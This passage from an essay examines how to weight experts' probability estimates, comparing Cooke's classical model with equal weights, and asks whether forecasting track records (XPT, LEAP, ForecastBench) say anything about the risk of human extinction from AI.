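Jack may well get nothing at all, because the model sets the weight of anyone below a chosen calibration score to zero. With $C_i$ for expert $i$'s calibration score, $I_i$ for her information score and $\alpha$ for the cut-off, her weight is

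$$w_i = \frac{C_i\, I_i\, \mathbf{1}[C_i \ge \alpha]}{\sum_j C_j\, I_j\, \mathbf{1}[C_j \ge \alpha]}$$

where the expression in bold is 1 if the expert reaches the cut-off and 0 if she does not. To choose $\alpha$, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn. She treats the resulting aggregate as if it were another expert, scores it on the seeds, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product. The cut-off also discourages strategic answers, since in the long run experts can expect the most weight if they state their real beliefs.

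This procedure often gives one expert all the weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists the scores from 33 studies that clients commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. In 14 of them, the aggregate has the same scores as the best single expert, which suggests that this expert got all the weight. Hanea and Nane reply that the experts with no weight still contribute, because their answers help to set the range for each question, and that they often know much the same things as the experts who keep their weight. An official who has invited twenty people may still find it hard to explain why only one of them got any weight.

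### Why the weights are so steep

The calibration score falls faster and faster as an expert's ranges miss more outcomes. This table assumes ten seeds, with the misses split evenly between the two ends and the other outcomes split evenly around the median:

| Outcomes outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.0018 |
| 8 | 0.000005 |
| 10 | 0.0000000006 |

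Going from two misses to four divides the score by eight, and going from six to eight divides it by about 350, because p-values shrink roughly exponentially as $D$ grows. More seeds make the weights differ even more, since $D$ is proportional to the number of seeds. If Ivy and Jack had answered twenty seeds with the same shares in each interval as before, her calibration score would be almost 290,000 times his instead of about 380 times.

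The information score has much less influence. Among 322 experts in studies from before 2006, Hanea and Nane found scores from 0.25 to 3.81, so the most informative expert scored only 15 times as high as the least informative. Jack would need to be 380 times as informative as Ivy to match her weight. This smaller influence is deliberate, because a narrow range that misses the answer misleads anyone who relies on it.

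Jack's results are also fairly normal for an expert. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were "statistically accurate", their term for well calibrated. In the older studies, 73% of experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Colson and Cooke found that the best calibration score in a panel was typically 890,000 times the worst. An analyst who weights everyone equally is therefore usually giving a lot of weight to people whose ranges are much too narrow.

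But a score this sensitive also reacts to differences that don't matter. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who state identical 90% ranges on ten questions. One of them gets four medians exactly right, yet her calibration score is 0.39, compared with 0.83 for the other. The model counts an outcome equal to the median as below it, so her exact answers made her results look skewed towards outcomes below her medians. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should regard both experts as well calibrated and not read much into the difference, but the formula still gives her about half the other expert's weight.

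### Tests on past studies

An obvious check on the model is to compare its performance-weighted aggregate with the equal-weight aggregate on the seed questions. The performance-weighted aggregate had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies.

Robert Clemen pointed out in 2008 that it is too easy to test performance weights on the same seed questions used to set them, because the analyst chooses the weights that do well on those questions. He instead removed one seed question at a time, computed the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14 studies he tried. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to performance weights would occur about 21% of the time.

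Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose a coin has come up heads five times and tails five times. One expert had put the probability of heads at 80% and another at 20%. If the analyst weights them by the probability each gave these results, they get equal weights and the aggregate is 50%. If she leaves out one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, so the aggregate probability of heads rises to 68% and the missing tail gets 32%. Whichever toss she removes, the expert who was worse at predicting it gets more weight. Over all ten tosses, the weighted forecasts give the actual results about a hundredth of the probability that a constant forecast of 50% would.

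The objection is sound, but it doesn't fully justify the method. If the analyst used the 68% forecast for ten new tosses and five came up tails, her forecast would give those results half the probability that a constant 50% forecast would. Weights that shift this much after one result make worse predictions even in a fair test.

#### Holding back a fifth of the questions

Colson and Cooke tried to avoid the bias by holding back several questions at once. For each study, they computed weights from 80% of the seeds and scored both aggregates on the other 20%, then repeated this for every possible 80/20 split. Performance weights had the higher average score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The typical ratio of the two scores was 1.44. On a related measure that uses training sets of every size, performance weights scored higher in 54 of 73 studies,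 including 40 older ones.

These results are good evidence that about ten questions can detect differences between experts. They show less clearly what the official would gain. When 80% of the seed questions were used for training, the performance-weighted aggregate had about three-quarters of the equal-weight aggregate's calibration score and about twice its information score. Multiplying these ratios gives 1.5, which accounts for the advantage of performance weighting. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small because individual experts' scores differ by factors of thousands.

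Clemen's suspicion was therefore at least partly right. Hanea and Nane found that, on the seed questions used to set the weights, performance weights were clearly better calibrated than equal weights in 51% of 63 studies and clearly worse in only 8%. On questions that the analyst holds back when setting the weights, performance weights lose their advantage in calibration but keep their advantage in information.

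Equal weights do better on calibration than the individual experts' scores would suggest. In 32 of Colson and Cooke's studies, the equal-weight aggregate had a calibration score above 0.05, and this comparison isn't circular because equal weights don't use the seed questions. Overconfident experts who disagree have narrow ranges in different places, so averaging their distributions produces a wide range. That may suit the official better if she wants to be prepared for surprises, but she has more reason to want performance weights if she has to choose between two policies and the wide range is compatible with both.

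The numbers also warrant some caution. In a study with ten seeds, 20% is two questions, which is very few for judging whether 90% ranges are the right width. Cooke is testing his own model, and other researchers have had mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 older studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke doubt these findings because some of the underlying scores differ a lot from those the model's standard software produces.

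The advantage also varies greatly between studies. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted aggregate's score ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 times that of the equal-weight one. In the study with the lowest ratio, performance weights had looked much better than equal weights on the full set of seeds. Performance weighting tended to help more when the best expert on the panel was better calibrated (rank correlation 0.50). The typical ratio was 1.54 in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 in the others. The number of experts and the number of seeds did not predict how much performance weighting helped.

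#### Tests with probabilities of events

All of this evidence concerns quantities, whereas most questions about AI catastrophe ask for the probability of an event. The classical model has a version for events, but analysts have rarely used it because it needs many more seed questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events a 10% probability each, two or more will happen about a quarter of the time, so ten events are weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is.

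The best data come from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, analysed one team's forecasts on 155 questions about politics, economics and war. The team had 150 participants over the four years, and none answered more than 96 of the questions. The team put each year's best performers into a "super-group" the next year without telling them. With equal weights in every group, the super-group had a better Brier score than the ordinary groups in 2013–14. Using Cooke's weights instead improved the super-group's score slightly more. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to compute them.

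The same data support the decision to base the weights mainly on calibration. Participants could give a range around each probability, and Hanea and colleagues found little sign that people who gave narrower ranges had better Brier scores. Weighting participants by confidence alone would therefore not have reliably favoured the better forecasters.

In *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) looked for substitutes for seed questions. They compared 21 rules for combining probabilities on three datasets. Many of the rules give more weight to people who show signs of being good forecasters, such as giving narrow ranges, writing long comments or scoring high on a quiz about statistics and research methods. In one dataset, 25 people judged whether 25 social science findings would replicate. The other two came from the IARPA tournament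 and covered 155 and 304 events.

Most of the rules did slightly better than the plain mean and the median. On the replication data, where the researchers could try all 21 rules, the Brier scores ranged only from 0.11 to 0.15. The rule that did best overall gives everyone equal weight and then extremizes the mean, but the researchers had tuned it on the outcomes it was meant to predict. The researchers could not say whether weighting by these signs was worth the extra work for participants.

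### The case for equal weights

The main critics of performance weights are Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who set out their objections in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015). As Hanea and colleagues recount the debate, Bolger and Rowe doubt that analysts can measure stable differences between experts well enough to base weights on them. They also criticise how the classical model trades off calibration against information. Another participant in the debate thought that information usually mattered more than calibration, which would reverse Cooke's priorities.

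Bolger and Rowe's other complaint is about what counts as a test. The official wants to know whether the weights improve answers to the questions she cares about, while the cross-validation studies only show that they improve answers to more seed questions. Cooke's supporters accept that this is a limitation. Analysts use expert judgement when data are missing, so they rarely find out the true answers later. Hanea and colleagues think that validation on seeds is still much better than none. That seems right where the seeds closely resemble the target questions, and it is a weaker argument the less they do. (Whether records on answerable questions say anything about AI catastrophe is a separate problem.)

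#### Errors in the weights

There is also a purely statistical reason why equal weights can win. Suppose two experts estimate a quantity, their errors are independent and average out to zero, and the variances of their errors are $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. If the first expert gets weight $w$, the error of the aggregate has variance

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2$$

This is smallest when $w = \sigma_2^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$, so the better expert should get more weight. But the analyst doesn't know the variances. She has to estimate them from the experts' past errors, and her weights will be partly a matter of luck. The table shows what happens on average if she uses ten seeds and the errors are normally distributed:

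| True variances of the two experts' errors | Variance with the best weights | With equal weights | With weights estimated from ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.86 |

If one of two experts is much worse than the other, weights estimated from their past results are clearly better than equal weights. If the two are about equally good, equal weights do better, because most of the difference in their past results is luck. With a larger panel, the analyst has to estimate more weights, and each estimate can be wrong.

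This is why Bolger and Rowe's position is compatible with the cross-validation results. The experts within those studies' panels differed enormously in calibration, as in the bottom row. A panel of people who have all learned to give sensible ranges would be closer to the top row. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, cites the prevailing view that simple averages usually outperform more complex models, and explains that the complex models need more data than human experts typically supply. In his own simulations, he gave the models 250 questions to learn how to combine up to ten experts, whereas a classical-model study typically has about ten questions.

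The classical model is particularly prone to this problem among good experts. A perfectly calibrated expert's calibration score is the p-value of a true hypothesis, so with many seeds it is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts are equally informative, there is a 50% chance that one gets more than twice the other's weight, and a 10% chance that one gets more than ten times as much. The model is good at detecting that Jack is overconfident, but it can't reliably distinguish Ivy from another careful expert. An analyst could keep most of the benefit by using the seeds only to exclude people like Jack and weighting the rest equally.

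### Contribution weights and small crowds

Other methods also use past results but ask less of them. David Budescu and Eva Chen, in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015), measure how much each person improves the group. Let $B_q$ be the Brier score of the whole group's mean forecast on question $q$, and $B_q^{-i}$ the score of the mean when the analyst leaves out person $i$. Over $N$ resolved questions, that person's contribution is

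$$c_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\left(B_q^{-i} - B_q\right)$$

An expert's contribution is positive if the group does worse without her. Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose contribution is zero or negative and weight the others in proportion to theirs.

Weighting experts by how much they improve the group's score mainly rewards them for being right when the others are wrong. Suppose Kira is one of four forecasters, and the event they are forecasting happens. If the other three average 90% and she says 95%, she lowers the group's Brier score by only 0.002. If they average 30% and she says 70%, she lowers it by 0.13. Her second forecast is further from the truth but earns about 55 times as much credit because the others were much further off. A weight based only on her own Brier score would give her more credit for the first forecast, even though the others were already nearly right.

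Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events. It beat equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. A large contribution can still come from one lucky guess against the crowd, so the method needs enough resolved questions for luck to even out.

In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick rank judges by a sign of ability, such as their accuracy on several recent questions, and take an equally weighted average of the top five judges' answers. The analyst needs only a rough ranking and doesn't have to estimate how much better one judge is than another. In simulations and 90 existing datasets, groups of five did well in a wide range of conditions, while the average of everyone and the single best judge each did badly in some of them.

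Averaging five experts instead of choosing one reduces the damage from a bad choice but doesn't remove it. Suppose a panel has five good experts whose errors have a variance of 1 and five poor ones whose errors have a variance of 4, all independent. The error variance is 0.25 for the mean of all ten, 0.20 for the mean of the five good experts, and 1 for any one good expert alone. But if the record is misleading and one poor expert replaces a good one in the group of five, that group's variance rises to 0.32, and averaging all ten would have been better.

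The superforecasters in the XPT got that status through a much more drastic selection of this kind. The Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA tournament, picked the first superforecasters based on their results. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving 98% of the project's participants a weight of zero.

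## Whether forecasting records carry over to AI risk

In the XPT, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI was about an eighth of the domain experts'. An official who prefers the lower figure because of the superforecasters' record assumes that skill at forecasting events such as next year's elections carries over to forecasting whether humanity will survive the century.

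Nobody can directly test whether forecasting records carry over to AI risk, but researchers can test related claims. So far, they have found that superforecasters have not forecast AI progress better than domain experts, and that people with good short-run records do not lean towards a particular view of long-run risk.

### The XPT's resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute analysed the forecasts in September 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than actually occurred. These are the probabilities they had given to four of the outcomes:

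| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts did better here, but they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost \$7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was \$4.50 and the experts' was \$3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard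 deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference.

An official who cares only about AI might ignore the hydrogen question and compare the groups on the four AI questions. The domain experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters. If the outcomes were independent, she could multiply the four ratios, and the evidence would favour the domain experts by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes depend on how fast AI models were improving, so she may be counting one surprise four times. In that case, the evidence favours the domain experts by only about 3 to 1.

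Suppose she trusted the groups equally at first and now uses these ratios to weight their medians for extinction from AI, which were 3% and 0.38%. Her estimate rises from 1.7% to 2.3% with the smaller ratio and to 3.0% with the larger. Both calculations rely on the assumption she is unsure about, that the group with the better forecasts of AI progress also has the better forecast of extinction.

#### Simple rules and the median

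Participants were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant to roughly the 84th percentile. This gain was more than five times the accuracy gap between the groups, so combining forecasts helped far more than choosing the better group would have. The median did not beat trend extrapolation, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

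The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. This makes it hard to judge forecasts of extinction by the same questions. The no-change rule gives extinction a probability of zero, and it would keep its excellent record for as long as humanity survived. A forecaster who habitually expects little to change would also look skilled on such questions, even if she knew nothing about catastrophes.

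#### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the better forecasters were no more likely to be optimistic or pessimistic about the coming century than the worse ones.

This fits the comparison between the groups, which had similar accuracy scores but very different estimates of extinction risk. It also agrees with *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters on when AI will match people at most valuable work. That report cites an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which expert forecasts were indistinguishable from non-expert ones.

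### What accuracy weights can change

If accuracy is unrelated to beliefs about risk, weighting people by accuracy should leave the average estimate of risk about where it was. A short identity shows why. Let $w_i$ be the weight of expert $i$, $p_i$ her probability, and $\bar{w}$ and $\bar{p}$ the plain means of the weights and probabilities. The covariance of the weights and the probabilities is

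$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-\bar{w})(p_i-\bar{p})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_ip_i-\bar{w}\,\bar{p}$$

Dividing by $\bar{w}$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\bar{p}+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,p)}{\bar{w}}$$

The left side is the weighted mean. It differs from the plain mean only if people with large weights tend to give higher or lower answers than people with small ones. If the covariance between weights and answers is zero, the two means are equal, even if one expert has a hundred times another's weight.

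The panel's seven answers run from 0.1% to 80%, with a mean of 18.2%. The official could double the weights of the three people with the best forecasting records. The mean would then fall to 13.0% if those three gave the lowest answers, or rise to 24.8% if they gave the highest. If she doubled the weights of three people chosen at random, the mean would average 18.2% over all 35 possible choices.

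On a panel this small, though, any one random choice of experts typically moves the mean by about four percentage points, depending mainly on whether it includes the person who said 80%. Weights based on an irrelevant record therefore add noise, and the official could easily mistake the resulting change for something she had learned from the experts' records.

The identity does not apply to the median, but the practical conclusion is similar. If the most accurate quarter of participants has about the same median as the rest, dropping the rest will not change the median much.

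The XPT participants' estimates of extinction risk differ by orders of magnitude, so some must be much closer to the truth than others. The participants' scores on questions about hydrogen prices and mathematics tests have not helped to identify which ones.

### How many questions it takes

Thirty-eight questions may also be too few to measure anyone's skill. Suppose two forecasters' Brier scores would differ by 0.02 in the long run. This is a substantial difference, two and a half times the gap between the mean and the geometric mean of odds on Metaculus's questions. On any single question, luck can make the difference much larger or reverse it. If the per-question difference has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.15, the average over $N$ independent questions has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. For a true difference $\delta$, the number of questions needed is

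$$N=\left(\frac{z\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With $z=1.96$, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, this gives about 216 questions. Even then, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of a significant lead, because the expected difference is right at the threshold. Raising that chance to 80% requires $z=2.80$, or about 440 questions. With 38 questions, the chance is about 13%.

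The institute's finding of no correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear. Noise in the accuracy scores makes real correlations look smaller. If half of the variation in participants' scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and beliefs about risk would show up as about 0.14 on average. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the institute would probably have missed it. The data are good evidence against a strong relationship but provide little evidence either way about a weak one. An official who wants to weight the XPT's participants by accuracy still has no measured correlation to justify doing so.

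Adding questions helps less if their outcomes depend on the same thing. The earlier formula for the effective number of experts, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, applies to questions too. If the difference between two forecasters' scores has a correlation of 0.05 from one question to another, 440 questions are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and even a million are equivalent to no more than 20. The correlation is probably higher for AI questions. Someone who expected fast progress will have beaten someone who expected slow progress on nearly all of them since 2022, and the official would learn little from that about which of the two is better at forecasting anything else.

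### Newer checks on forecasts of AI progress

Some of LEAP's forecasts can now be checked too. In its fourth wave, at the end of 2025, the panel forecast the best score an AI system would achieve on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

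The apparent error of several years is based on a test set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that AI systems could solve. The median expert was still wrong, but each problem counts for almost seven percentage points, so the benchmark is too coarse to show by how much.

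In the eighth wave, respondents forecast a measure of AI ability from the testing organisation METR. METR times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The public's forecast was already too low, and the other two would be too low as well if the record rose by more than about 20 minutes in the almost eight months that remained.

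A different group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had heard about the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought such machines had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

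| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |
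| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents' benchmark forecasts were fairly good, and two were almost exactly right. They were much worse at forecasting effects outside the laboratory. Part of the error on revenue came from the survey, which gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure of \$4.7 billion when the true figure was about \$6.4 billion. But even the tripling that the more optimistic respondents expected would have raised revenue from the correct figure to only about \$19 billion.

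The forecasters also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' danger. Three of these questions resolved, all "yes". The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, but they are closer to the official's concerns than a mathematics benchmark. The largest error, the 30% forecast, underestimated the danger.

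Worried people who expect rapid progress are not necessarily better forecasters because, as with Todd's comparison of forecasts, anyone who expects rapid progress will look more accurate during a period of it. Epoch's comparison within the group is more informative. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, who did slightly better, but not significantly so. Here too, neither side of the longer-run dispute was clearly more accurate in the short run.

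### AI systems as forecasters

Human forecasters rarely have time to answer 440 questions, but an AI system can answer thousands. If such systems forecast as well as superforecasters, the official could at least measure their skill precisely.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that automatically generates new questions and scores AI systems on them. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters'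 median on market questions.

If the announcement is right, parity came sooner than most forecasters expected. In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster had predicted that AI systems would beat the superforecasters' benchmark score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. But failing to find a difference between the systems and the superforecasters does not show that they are equally accurate. A test of whether Cassi's system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a moderate advantage for either side. The institute cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024, so it has to use a statistical adjustment to compare people and machines that answered different questions.

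Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the comparison on those grounds. It adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the points are fair. Its earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, and that three had dropped below them by April as more questions resolved. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* expected this sort of thing, because if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck.

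Comparisons on Metaculus questions are less favourable to AI. Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested models on 464 questions and found that the best seemed to beat the crowd but were significantly less accurate than a group of expert forecasters. In July 2026, Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolated from Metaculus's results and put the best AI systems at about 31 on the site's scale, compared with 36 for top professionals.

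#### Copying the market

The most useful criticism for the official concerns what the market questions measure. For these questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the price or crowd forecast from the source site as it stood ten days before their answers are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date, which forecasters do not see and which tends to be slightly more accurate than the earlier one. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

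The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. On market questions, the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market. Cassi's system scored −0.0220 and the superforecasters −0.0173. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and the 95% interval for their score runs from −0.035 to −0.002, so the difference of about 0.005 between the two scores could easily be due to chance.

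Dominus argues that both entries should be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Both beat the market on this more lenient test. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference point from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it already topped the same leaderboard.

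ForecastBench also runs some standard models with and without showing them the ten-day-old market price. On a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. So nearly all of these models' apparent skill on market questions came from a price other people had set. Nobody can supply a comparable price for human extinction, because nobody could collect on a winning bet that it would happen. A person or model whose skill consists of making small improvements to market prices would therefore find that skill of little use on that question.

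The specialised systems may be better than these standard models when they have no price to start from. A longer record on ForecastBench would include enough questions to show how good they are at ForecastBench, but the official would be as unsure as before about whether that skill carries over to AI risk.

### The objection to using extinction probabilities at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers should stop trying to choose between the estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A probability that nobody can justify does not provide one, even if many experts share it.

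An insurer can use past car accidents to justify an estimate of accident risk, but a forecaster has no past cases to justify an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. Analysts have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

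She could instead rely on a well-supported theory. This works for asteroids, even though no large one has struck in recorded history. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to block enough sunlight to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and future AI systems will behave.

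A forecaster who has no past cases or theory to draw on can only point to her record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record of calling many elections correctly would not make someone credible if she announced that aliens were about to land. The XPT's results, published a year after their essay, support them on this point.

#### Can a record reveal exaggerated fears?

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a stronger claim, that a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks would escape detection. In their thought experiment, F and G both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F reports it, but G never gives a probability below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each have to make on the order of a hundred million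 forecasts before F had a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, or about a trillion for a better Brier score.

Those numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events in the example, and most of the difference between their scores comes from which events each happened to get. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical on 99% of them and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough with either score, or about 1,000 if an analyst asked only about events with true probabilities below 1%.

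The most extreme exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% had been right, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one happening, so the forecaster was probably exaggerating.

Researchers could therefore measure this bias using floods, air crashes or bank failures. They still could not show that a person who judges floods well also judges AI well, so the official still faces the lack of comparable cases, which is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

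#### Reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are inflated, partly because worried people are more likely to enter the field. They add that the logarithmic score heavily penalizes underestimates of rare events, which encourages unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range.

This second effect is real but does not make the answer wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. She gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and about 5,000 times the lower one. The official also needs the mean to calculate expected losses. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the scoring rule rewards the mean, and suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively call their belief. The earlier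 dispute between the mean and the median therefore also applies to a single person's uncertainty.

They are also inconsistent about superforecasters. They argue that no forecasting record is relevant to AI extinction, but then say that anyone who does use the numbers should prefer the superforecasters' numbers to the AI experts', because past research found that forecasting experts do better. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of that research, found surprisingly few studies that compare the two groups. In the best of those studies, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The XPT has since found the same.

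#### What the official should do without a reliable number

The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accuses the essay of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, in which a probability expresses how confident someone is and does not have to come from past cases. This only partly addresses the essay's argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to people who do not share its confidence.

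A better defence of such forecasts is that the alternative is usually a vague word. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers could take "negligible" to mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Officials who refuse to state a probability also still act on an implicit one. If a safety rule is worth its cost only when the risk exceeds 10%, an official who rejects it because of the cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

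Uncertainty about AI risk also does not support one side of the policy debate over the other. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed that good policies should help if the risk is low, but thought they should also help if it is high.

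They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This is a reasonable political position, but it does not follow from the unreliability of forecasts. Someone who thinks companies should have to show that their products are safe could use the same unreliable forecasts as a reason for caution.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* takes roughly that view, though not in reply to them. It argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. On this argument, the official does not need to know whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate. A rule that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would save about three million lives in expectation at the lower figure and 24 million at the higher, counting only people alive today, and she might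 well adopt it in either case.

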